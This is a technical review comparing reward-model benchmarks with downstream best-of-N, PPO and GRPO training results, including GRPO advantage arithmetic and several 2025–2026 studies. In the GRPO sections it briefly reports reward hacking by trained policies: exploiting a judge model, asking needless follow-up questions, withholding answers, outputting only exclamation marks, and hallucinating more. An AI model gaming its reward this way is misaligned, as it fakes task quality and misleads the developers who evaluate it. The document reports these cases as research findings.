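In the best-of-16 experiment, which gave the correlation of 0.87, all 113 reward models chose from the same answers generated by Tulu 3 8B SFT, so their results differ only because they chose different answers. The questions came from seven tests of math, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat.

Malik and colleagues tried three stronger generators (the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) but dropped them because too many of their answers were correct. With the weak generator, a reward model that picked good answers on one of the seven tests tended to do so on the others. One symptom of the problem was that this pattern disappeared with the stronger generators.

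Two reward models can score differently on a question with a checkable answer only if the candidates include both right and wrong answers. Suppose one reward model picks a right answer on 80% of these mixed questions and another on 60%. If half of all questions are mixed, their overall accuracy differs by 10 points. If a stronger generator leaves only a tenth of the questions mixed, the difference shrinks to 2 points, which a little noise can hide.

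The policies that Malik and colleagues excluded are closer to the ones developers would want to improve. For those policies, the experiment suggests that the choice among decent reward models makes little difference to best-of-16 results on these seven tests. The choice would probably matter again on harder questions.

### Seventeen reward models under PPO

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with different base models, data, learning rates and numbers of epochs. For the PPO runs, which also started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, they chose 17 of these models that cover a wide range of benchmark scores.

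Malik and colleagues trained the reward models on two preference data sets. The Tulu set has 270,000 pairs, and PPO used the same prompts. The Skywork set has 80,000 pairs, which its makers selected from public data to produce reward models with high benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues also trained on Tulu pairs with flipped labels to get some very poor reward models for comparison.

Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on the nine outcome tests. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained from the same starting model on the Tulu preference data, averaged 60.3. The best-of-16 column below averages a different set of tests, so its numbers can only be compared with one another.

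| No. | Base of the reward model | Preference data | Learning rate, epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Matched* | | | | | |
| 1 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 1×10⁻⁶, 2 | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 1×10⁻⁶, 1 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
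| 5 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1×10⁻⁶, 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1×10⁻⁶, 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 2×10⁻⁵, 1 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 2×10⁻⁵, 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| | *Matched, with flipped labels* | | | | | |
| 10 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 2×10⁻⁵, 1 | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
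| 11 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 1×10⁻⁶, 1 | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| | *Different post-trained base* | | | | | |
| 13 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tulu | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
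| | *Different prompts* | | | | | |
| 16 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3×10⁻⁶, 2 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

(The paper gives the benchmark scores twice, with differences of up to 0.6 points. These are the ones it sets beside the other benchmarks.)

### PPO results level off among decent reward models

The first nine reward models span almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them using PPO scored within 1.2 points of one another, all close to Tulu 3 8B DPO. Number 9 has the lowest benchmark score of the nine and is the worst at best-of-16 by more than 3 points, but the policy trained with it scored 60.2, slightly above the group's average.

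The order of the nine reward models is probably noise. Models 4 and 7 have the same base, data and listed settings, but their policies differ by 0.8 points, two thirds of the spread among the nine. The policies from models 13 and 14, a similar pair, differ by 1.3 points.

Very bad reward models did hurt PPO results. Number 12, which nearly always scores a worse answer higher, lowered the policy's score to 16 points below its starting level. Number 11, which scores slightly below chance on the benchmark, left the policy's score unchanged. Number 10, which scores 41.4, raised it by about 2 points. PPO results stopped improving once the reward model's benchmark score reached somewhere between 41 and 50, at least for reward models of this origin.

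The plateau may occur partly because scattered reward model mistakes affect PPO less than best-of-16. When the reward model chooses a wrong response in best-of-16, that question is answered incorrectly. PPO uses thousands of scores to update the same weights, so mistakes that aren't systematic partly cancel out. This explanation would also fit the results of Ivison and colleagues.

Malik and colleagues may also have narrowed the spread by how they measured the outcome. For each reward model, they report the best intermediate checkpoint across various hyperparameters, chosen using the same tests whose scores they report. A reward model that gives good results only briefly, or with only one setting, can therefore score as well as one that works reliably. A developer with the budget for only one run might see larger differences between reward models.

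The policy or the training recipe could also explain the ceiling. All nine runs used the same 8B model, the same prompts and a low learning rate of 3×10⁻⁷, and a DPO run without a reward model reached the same level of performance. The better reward models might have produced better policies with a longer run or harder prompts.

### The correlation changes sign without the three worst reward models

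Pearson correlations calculated from the published table show how much the verdict on the benchmark depends on which reward models are in the sample.

| Correlation with the PPO result | All 17 | Without the three with flipped labels | The nine matched ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| First RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
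| PPE, checked answers | 0.78 | −0.72 | −0.44 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| Best-of-16 result | 0.85 | −0.54 | −0.11 |

(RM-Bench is a benchmark that tests whether style distracts a reward model from content.)

Across all 17 reward models, each of the five benchmarks appears to predict PPO results well. This is entirely due to the three deliberately spoiled reward models, which score badly everywhere. Without them, every correlation is negative, because the Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores and the lowest PPO results. PPO results barely vary among the nine matched reward models, so the figures in the last column mean little.

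The bottom row rules out the explanation that the benchmark questions are simply too artificial to predict PPO. Best-of-16 uses the actual policy's answers and real outcome tests, yet it fails to predict PPO in the same way. RewardBench 2 still predicts best-of-16, with a correlation of 0.91 over all 17, 0.65 over the 14 and 0.71 over the nine. So the benchmark measures something real about these reward models, but PPO results depend on something else.

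PPE's human votes seem to be a partial exception, mostly because they barely separate the 14 reward models, which all score between 59.5% and 63.5%. The three Llama-based models score about the same as the best of the matched ones instead of ahead of them. A developer who relied on this measure would have had less reason to choose the Llama-based models, but no reason to avoid them.

### Is lineage the cause?

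Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same post-trained model. The match need not be exact, since reward models 1 and 3 started from Tulu 3 8B RL, a later stage of the same training pipeline, and did as well as those that started from the policy itself. The mismatched reward models are also fairly closely related to the policy, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Tulu 3 models all come from the same pre-trained Llama.

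In two of the table's comparisons, the base model is the only listed setting that changes. The first compares reward model 2 with models 13 and 14, all trained for one epoch on both data sets at the same learning rate. Replacing the Tulu base with the Llama one raised the benchmark score by over 4 points and the best-of-16 result by about 2, but lowered the PPO result by 4.6 and 5.9. The second compares model 15 with models 4 and 7, all trained on Tulu data alone, and shows the same pattern, with PPO drops of 3.1 and 3.9 points. These drops are several times the difference between repeated runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

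Malik and colleagues tested only a Tulu policy, which covers half of the lineage-match claim that Llama-based reward models suit a Llama-based policy and Tulu-based ones suit a Tulu policy. Their data fit equally well with the idea that reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct work poorly for training any policy. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same reward models to see whether the order reverses.

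It is also unclear how a mismatch would hurt PPO results. The Llama-based reward models judge the starting policy's answers very well, since they lead at best-of-16. They may become less accurate once PPO has changed the policy, but overoptimisation usually begins with a rise in true quality, and picking the best checkpoint should have captured that rise. Number 13's best checkpoint was only 0.4 points above the starting level. Unless quality began to decline before the first checkpoint, this looks more like a policy that hardly learned anything useful.

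Low reward variance could produce that, if Llama-based reward models score the policy's answers so similarly that the differences don't outweigh the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues reran these reward models with a penalty of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and they still lagged behind. The lower penalty would compensate for score gaps about a third smaller, but not for gaps much smaller than that. The paper does not report the reward variance of its reward models, although measuring it requires no training.

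The RewardBench 2 paper also reports that each reward model slightly favours text from its own base model or that model's relatives, regardless of what data the reward model was trained on. This result comes from having reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward a Tulu policy for sounding like Llama. That alone shouldn't hurt much, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is better than Tulu 3 8B SFT at the kind of tests used here.

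### Reward models trained on other prompts

Malik and colleagues group reward models 16 and 17 with the Llama-based ones. Both come from the matching base model but were trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, below all nine policies trained with matched reward models.

The Llama-based reward models were strong on the benchmark and at best-of-16 but weak under PPO. The paper describes the whole category this way, but the description does not fit these two, which scored 50.0 and 49.2 at best-of-16, lower than every matched reward model except number 9. Their best-of-16 and PPO results therefore broadly agree, while their benchmark results differ from both.

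The domain scores suggest why. They are available for number 16 and for a close counterpart that was trained on Tulu data, but from the same base, at the same learning rate and also for two epochs.

| Preference data | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 62.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 57.5 | 66.7 |
| Tulu | 74.3 | 35.6 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 56.1 | 63.5 |

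Skywork data gives the higher average only because of Focus and Safety. Over the other four domains, Tulu data leads by 57.1 to 54.7. None of the seven best-of-16 tests measures safety, and Focus scores correlate less well with those tests than the benchmark average does. The tests therefore didn't reflect a large part of what these reward models learned from the Skywork data. The models might have looked better if a safety test had been included.

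It is also hard to tell whether the prompts are what matters, because the Tulu preference data differs from Skywork's in other ways. It is more than three times as large, and GPT-4o labelled it. It also includes answers written by the policy itself, Tulu 3 8B SFT, so a reward model trained on it learns from the kind of answers it will later score.

*Chasing the Tail*, a 2025 paper on reward models that use written rubrics, includes a small experiment on that last point. It trained reward models on pairs of answers from either the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4.1 judging preference in both cases. It then used each reward model to train the policy with GRPO.

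| Answers used to train the reward model | Win rate after GRPO | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The policy's own answers worked better than the stronger model's on both measures. Using both kinds of answers raised the win rate but not the score on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The paper suggests that the extra answers may have taught the reward model to favor superficial features that raise an automatic judge's ratings. Here too the reward model's base (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) was unrelated to the policy, but it was the same in all three rows, so the differences must come from the data.

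### Copying the recipe instead of the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues advise that a developer using best-of-N can take a high-scoring reward model from the leaderboard, but one using PPO should find out how that reward model was made and train a new one the same way, starting from a model related to the policy. VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* gives companies the same advice and adds that a ready-made reward model is also sufficient for data filtering.

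The first half of the advice is well supported, but only for one generator. For the second half, the evidence that a recipe carries over comes mostly from the benchmark itself. Malik and colleagues tried five 7B and 8B post-trained models as a base, and for each one, combining the Skywork and Tulu data gave a higher average benchmark score than using either alone. Under PPO, combining the data made no difference. The three matched reward models trained on both data sets produced policies that scored 59.8 to 60.4, while the six trained on Tulu data alone produced policies that scored 59.5 to 60.7.

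In one case, a developer who followed the benchmark would choose the worse training data. A Tulu-based reward model scores higher when trained on Skywork data than on Tulu data, but the resulting policy is 1 to 4 points worse on the PPO outcome tests. The advice therefore helps developers avoid a bad pairing of reward model and policy, but the experiment gives no evidence that a higher benchmark score improves the policy once the two are matched.

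Training a new reward model also costs more than downloading one. The experiment doesn't show how often developers would need to train one, because the PPO runs only used reward models that share the policy's tokenizer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the best base for a small reward model, with a benchmark score of 73.3, but it was left out of the PPO runs because it has a different tokenizer. All three reward models that failed came from the same base model.

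### Later work on mismatched pairs

In their paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Malik and colleagues say they believe they are the first to identify the lineage effect. No controlled replication seems to have appeared since, but several later papers contain indirect evidence from policies trained with reward models from other families.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) comes closest to the missing half of the test. It used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reward models from several families, and compared the resulting policies on 20 benchmarks. Skywork's Llama-based reward model did not stand out, although it should have had a clear advantage if lineage were decisive. But the reward models also differed in size and training data, which could have hidden a modest benefit from lineage.

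The paper's results also limit how far the PPO plateau generalises. The 1.8 and 7 billion parameter versions of its reward model, POLAR, do about equally well on preference tests, yet the larger one produced significantly better policies. With the 7B version, the Llama policy improved by 9.0% on average over its starting point and ended 6.7% ahead of the policy trained with another developer's 72B reward model. Accuracy on preference pairs was a poor guide to PPO results here, as it was in the Tulu experiment, where reward models with very different scores produced similar policies.

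By 2026, it was ordinary to use a reward model from a different model family than the policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) paired a 3B Llama-based reward model with two Qwen policies. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Skywork's Llama-based 8B reward model to train Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The trained Qwen model reached a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test with an automatic judge. The paper calls this the best result on the community leaderboard.

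A mismatched reward model can therefore contribute to a strong result, at least on a chat test, even when the tokenizers differ. Neither 2026 paper shows how well a matched reward model would have done with the same policy. Malik and colleagues measured a loss of 3 to 6 points in the average score across nine tests, most of which have checkable answers. A policy could lose that much on other tests and still have a high win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

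## What GRPO uses from a reward model, and what has been tested

The experiments described so far mostly used best-of-N, DPO, PPO or RLOO. GRPO, which has become a common alternative, trains on each answer's score relative to the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt. It is unaffected by some properties of the scores that matter in PPO, but depends on others that don't affect best-of-N.

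GRPO subtracts the group's average score $\bar r$ from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a second reward model gives $a r_i + b$ wherever the first gives $r_i$, with $a>0$, the result is the same:

$$\frac{(a r_i+b)-(a\bar r+b)}{a\,\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ can differ from prompt to prompt, so the arbitrary offsets between prompts left by Bradley-Terry training do no harm. The AI company Reflection used this property in training its language model Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge model compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer. Such judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so Reflection kept the order the same for all answers to a prompt. The bias then shifts the whole group's scores, and subtracting their average cancels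 it.

### Four answers to one prompt

The spacing between scores still matters. Suppose a policy gives four answers with true quality 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table lists five possible sets of scores, each ordered from the worst answer to the best, and the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Scores | Advantages | Pairs in the right order | Best-of-4 picks | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 6 of 6 | The best | 1.00 |
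| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 6 of 6 | The best | 1.00 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5.0 | −0.63, −0.58, −0.53, 1.73 | 6 of 6 | The best | 0.80 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.45, −0.45, −1.34, 1.34 | 3 of 6 | The best | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 1.34, 0.45 | 5 of 6 | The second best | 0.80 |

The last column shows how much one small training step improves the policy, compared with a step using evenly spaced, correctly ordered scores. If the answers are equally likely and each has its own logit, the average true quality $q$ rises in proportion to

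$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,q_i=\rho\,\sigma_q,$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between score and true quality within the group, and $\sigma_q$ is the spread of true quality. The reward model affects this quantity only through $\rho$.

Raising the top score from 0.4 to 5.0 changes neither the accuracy nor the best-of-4 choice, but it lowers the second-best answer's advantage from 0.45 to −0.53, so training makes that answer less likely. When the top score is far enough above the rest, GRPO gives the other three answers nearly equal negative advantages. The top answer's advantage can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ answers, which is 1.73 for four answers.

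The last two rows show that the better of two reward models for best-of-4 can be the worse one for GRPO. A reward model that ranks the best answer first but reverses the other three is perfect for best-of-4, but gives a fifth of the possible gain under GRPO. One that swaps the top two picks the second-best answer in best-of-4, but gives four fifths of the possible gain under GRPO. RewardBench 2's best-of-4 accuracy is therefore higher for the first model, even though the second is better for a GRPO step.

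This calculation covers a single step. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, the policy would settle on the top-scoring answer, and the order of the others would no longer matter. If a score is true quality plus independent normal noise, as in the model used earlier, $\rho$ equals $\sqrt d$, which also determines the best-of-N result. GRPO and best-of-N would then rank reward models in the same order, so any disagreement must come from other kinds of error.

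### Near-ties and low variance

Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 also give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. GRPO therefore gives as much weight to a group of answers with nearly equal scores as to a group with large differences. If the small differences are random errors, they partly cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to any answer with bullet points. On a prompt where the group's scores have a standard deviation of 2, the bonus is worth 0.05 standard deviations. Where the standard deviation is only 0.1, it is worth a whole one. Reflection gives an approximate equation for how such a habit spreads during GRPO training:

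$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of answers with the habit, $L$ is the log-odds of that share, $g$ is the habit's reward advantage in within-group standard deviations, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. By this equation, the bullet-point bonus is 20 times as strong on the prompt where the answers otherwise score alike. Reflection reports that the equation, with measurements taken before training, predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a bad habit.

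GRPO also changes the problem of low reward variance, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps between scores. It usually applies the KL penalty separately from the scores, so the penalty no longer outweighs small gaps. But if all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is still zero and the policy learns nothing from those scores. If the real differences are small compared with the reward model's errors, the division enlarges both.

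The same algebra that gives $\rho\,\sigma_q$ shows that, with the division, the reward model's average score rises in proportion to the score's standard deviation within a group, rather than its variance. Reflection tested a rule of this kind on 318 training runs. Its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual rise in each part of the reward, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the highest reward the starting policy could reach in several attempts. However, the rule predicts the training reward, so this doesn't test whether the answers improved.

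Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues, whose GRPO formula was given earlier, dropped this step when training their own reward model, and they describe the set-up for their translation policies as largely the same. They also shrank the policies' rewards to a range of 0 to 0.1 to make the updates gentler. Dividing by the standard deviation would have cancelled that change, so the translation runs probably skipped the division too. Without it, offsets still cancel, but the scale and variance of the rewards matter again. A paper can therefore report GRPO results from a version that is sensitive to reward scale.

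### Ranks in place of scores

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the spacing between scores is useful by discarding it. It keeps the reward model fixed and replaces GRPO's advantages with values based only on rank. The top answer in a group gets 2, the bottom one gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Four answers therefore get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, whether the top score is 0.4 or 5.0.

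The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with eight answers per prompt and mostly with a reward model from Skywork. GPT-5 compared the rank-trained policies with GRPO-trained ones on summarisation and chat. At the end of training, the rank-trained policies won between 49% and 59% of comparisons, depending on the policy, the task and sampling randomness, and about 54% on average. They also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

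The advantage is small, and the rank method also takes larger steps. The mean square of its advantages is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

compared with 1 for GRPO. With eight answers that makes a typical advantage about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their policies move away from the starting point faster, which could explain at least some of the speed-up. A fairer test would shrink the rank advantages to the same average size, or compare policies at equal KL divergence.

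Ranks also exaggerate small score differences within a group. If three answers score 0.100, 0.101 and 0.102 and a fourth scores 5, GRPO treats the first three almost alike, but the rank method separates them from each other by as much as it separates the third from the fourth. The modest gain still suggests that the size of this reward model's score gaps carried little useful information. Because the experiment changed the algorithm, its result can't show which of several reward models is best for GRPO.

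### One judge used in different ways

*RankBuffer* (2026) describes a low-compute method for ranking answers with a judge model. For each prompt, the method keeps an ordered list of earlier answers. The judge places each new answer in that list and compares new answers with each other only if they belong at the same position. The method then converts the resulting order into evenly spaced rewards for GRPO.

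The policy was Qwen3-8B, the judge was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and training used 1,000 prompts with eight answers each. In the comparison runs, the same judge scored each answer separately. These runs used GRPO and four other algorithms, so the results reflect both the algorithm and the ranking.

| Algorithm | What the judge supplies | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
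| None (starting policy) | | 31.1 | 35.0 |
| GPG | Separate scores | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | Separate scores | 56.2 | 45.7 |
| GDPO | Separate scores | 64.4 | 48.6 |
| GRPO | Separate scores | 72.7 | 53.1 |
| DAPO | Separate scores | 74.2 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | Ranks | 82.8 | 57.3 |

Under GRPO, ranks raised the average by 4.2 points. With separate scores, results differed by up to 8.3 points between algorithms. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, scored 7.4 points below ordinary GRPO. It also treats answer length differently, so the division may not explain the whole gap. A comparison of reward models through "GRPO-style" training could easily depend on which variant was used.

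The benefit of ranks is less certain than it appears from the table. The judge that supplied the rewards also scored all four tests, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's preferences would score higher. The method also started with ranked answers from a public data set, which the comparison runs didn't have. A version that built its list from the policy's own answers averaged 55.3, still above GRPO with separate scores. Updating the list during training raised one version's score by 2.3 points and lowered the other's by 1.2, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, it could come from having the judge compare answers, from spacing the rewards evenly, or from both.

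Reflection also found comparisons better than separate scores when training Beam to be helpful in conversation. In the comparisons, the judge chose one of five levels, from strongly preferring the reference answer to strongly preferring the policy's. With separate scores, each group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. Under full GRPO the narrow range alone would do no harm, so the problem was more likely ties, or errors that were large relative to the real differences. Reflection also tried the judge's unrounded preference probabilities, but these gave near-maximal rewards for tiny or non-existent improvements. The report gives no figures for the policies trained with separate scores or unrounded probabilities.

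Comparing responses with a fixed reference answer can also stop giving a useful training signal if the reference is too easy to beat. Some reference answers were too easy from the start, so rewards began near the maximum, and those from mid-sized models became too easy by the end of training. The same judge could therefore look useful or useless depending on the reference answers.

Reflection's first recipe improved the policy early on, but performance collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. With the second, which used a stronger judge and better reference answers, improvement levelled off early. The final version added fixes for the ways the policy had gamed the reward, including penalties for needless follow-up questions and for withholding an answer, and the policy improved throughout. These are versions of a whole recipe, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect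 of changing the reward model. But they show that the timing of the evaluation matters, since the first recipe would have looked successful at an early checkpoint.

Reflection rewrote the reasoning examples used in supervised fine-tuning to make them shorter and less formulaic. Before reinforcement learning, the new starting policy scored no better than the old one on Reflection's conversation test, but it improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe.

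### Different reward models under the same GRPO recipe

The machine translation experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest to ranking reward models by GRPO results. Their reward model, GRRM, processes all the candidate translations together and generates a comparison before scoring them. They developed it because judges that score translations separately often give several the top score. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum score to 28% to 64% of translations, depending on the test set, when it scored them one by one, and to 22% to 40% when it scored the whole group together.

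Yang and colleagues used five reward signals to train policies based on Qwen2.5-7B, with four translations per prompt. One policy reasons before translating, and the other translates directly. BLEURT compares a translation with a human reference, and CometKiwi estimates quality without one. The Bradley-Terry model and the separate-scoring judge are reward models the team trained for comparison with GRRM. The table shows how accurately three of the reward models ranked English-to-Chinese translations. It then shows the quality of the trained policies' translations from English into Chinese and into seven other languages, as scored by another language model.

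| Reward signal | Ranking accuracy, Chinese | Reasoning policy, Chinese | Reasoning policy, seven languages | Direct policy, Chinese | Direct policy, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 76.8 | 65.7 | 79.4 | 75.3 |
| BLEURT | | 85.5 | 82.0 | 81.2 | 77.5 |
| CometKiwi | | 84.5 | 75.4 | | |
| Bradley-Terry | 66.5% | 77.0 | 64.9 | 85.4 | 78.2 |
| Separate-scoring judge | 39.4% | 45.5 | 8.2 | 36.1 | 7.1 |
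| GRRM | 62.1% | 87.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 78.9 |

The Bradley-Terry model ranked English-to-Chinese translations more accurately than GRRM. But when the reasoning policy was trained with each reward model, GRRM raised the quality of those translations by 11 points, while the Bradley-Terry model barely improved them. With the direct policy, the two reward models did about equally well. How the Bradley-Terry model compared with GRRM in training therefore depended on the starting policy, even though its ranking accuracy was the same in both cases.

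Yang and colleagues found that policies trained with the Bradley-Terry model or the separate-scoring judge tended to write English when the task called for another language. The translations in the accuracy tests came from established translation systems. Those systems presumably make this mistake rarely, so a reward model could do well on the tests without learning to penalise it. The reasoning policy may have been more prone to this mistake because it was fine-tuned only on Chinese and English, while the direct policy was fine-tuned on all the languages. The direct policy's training also gave ten times as much weight to an extra term that trains the policy to imitate its own above-average answers, which may have kept it stable. Any of these differences, or the reasoning itself, could explain why the Bradley-Terry model failed with only one policy.

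These results only partly support the paper's argument that GRPO needs accurate ranking within a group. The separate-scoring judge had by far the lowest accuracy and produced by far the worst policies. But accuracy poorly predicted the difference between policies trained with GRRM and those trained with the Bradley-Terry model. On a set of difficult Chinese-English translations, GRRM was 15 points more accurate, but the direct policy trained with it led by only 2.5 points into English and 0.5 points into Chinese.

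Yang and colleagues acknowledge that because GRRM's scores are relative, the best of four bad translations may still score highly. The same problem arises with any reward model in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score and so always reinforces the highest-scoring answer unless all the scores are equal.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) shows how much the settings can matter. It trained four policies for tasks with images and text, using reward models that score one answer at a time. The runs covered two reward model designs and two combinations of learning rate and KL penalty. Two of the four ended in reward hacking: one policy answered every input with exclamation marks, and the other's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. The paper attributes these failures to the instability of absolute scores and reports none with a reward model that scores several answers together. But two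 of the runs with single-answer scoring also avoided hacking, so a single successful run with joint scoring would be weak evidence that joint scoring prevents it.

### The missing comparison with other methods

No published study seems to have ranked several reward models by their GRPO results and compared that ranking with the one from best-of-N, PPO or DPO. Yang and colleagues used GRRM to pick the best of four translations, which raised the reasoning policy's average score from 77.4 to 82.5 before GRPO training and from 87.6 to 88.3 after it. They didn't test the other reward models this way. Malik and colleagues validated RewardBench 2 with best-of-N and PPO, and the later *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used the same two protocols to validate its own benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

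The nearest exception is the small rerun by Razin and colleagues, in which one reward model's clear lead under RLOO disappeared under GRPO. This would be expected if the lead came partly from the scale of the model's scores, but results from a single policy can't establish that. The rubric experiment in *Chasing the Tail* compared three reward models only under GRPO.

The evidence on how well benchmarks predict GRPO results is therefore indirect. The arithmetic shows which properties of the scores the standard formula uses, and the 2026 experiments show that the reward signal, the GRPO variant and the starting policy can each change the outcome. None of these experiments measures how well a benchmark predicts GRPO results across a reasonable number of reward models.

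Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models would suit such a test, since their benchmark, best-of-16 and PPO results are already known. The test could also show whether the Llama-based reward models did badly under PPO because of their small score gaps. If so, GRPO with the division should remove much of their disadvantage.

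## Validation experiments in benchmarks for particular skills and settings

Since 2024, researchers have built many reward model benchmarks for narrower purposes than RewardBench. They often run one experiment that applies several reward models downstream, and conclude from it that the benchmark predicts downstream results. Most of these experiments include so few reward models that changing the rank of one can change the conclusion.

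Five of the benchmarks cover quite different skills. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models notice small errors and ignore length and formatting. *RMB* (2024) covers helpfulness and harmlessness across many everyday tasks. CARB, from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers ten cultures and their languages. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a counselling-dialogue benchmark based on cognitive behavioural therapy. *Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model prefers the answer that suits a particular user.

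| Benchmark | Reward models | Policy | Method | Outcome measure | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Several | Tulu 2 13B | Best-of-N | HumanEval (code), MATH | Rising trend, no coefficient |
| RM-Bench | 4 | Tulu 2 13B | PPO | Six tests of math, code and safety | Pearson 0.55 |
| *RMB* | Scalar ones only (8 on its leaderboard) | Several | Best-of-5 | MixEval, Arena-Hard, AdvBench | Positive Spearman, shown as a chart |
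| CARB | 20 | Several | Best-of-16 | Three multilingual culture tests | Strong positive Spearman, shown as a chart |
| CARB | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | GRPO | The same three tests | $r^2$ above 0.6 |
| *PRMB* | 9 | Four, of 3 to 7 billion parameters | Best-of-16 | Similarity to a counsellor's reply | Spearman 0.70 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Best-of-16 | User's rubric, scored by Qwen2.5-32B | Spearman 0.26 |
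| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | PPO | The same rubric and judge | Spearman 0.37 |

All five papers report that their new benchmark predicts results better than an older one. This may be partly because researchers have little reason to publish a check that their own benchmark fails.

### How much data the correlations rest on

Most RM-Bench items pair a correct GPT-4o answer with one that contains a subtle error. Each answer is written in three styles, from terse to long and formatted. In one example, a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48 and a version that confuses superposition with entanglement at 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake got 4.66. The benchmark's "hard accuracy" covers only comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

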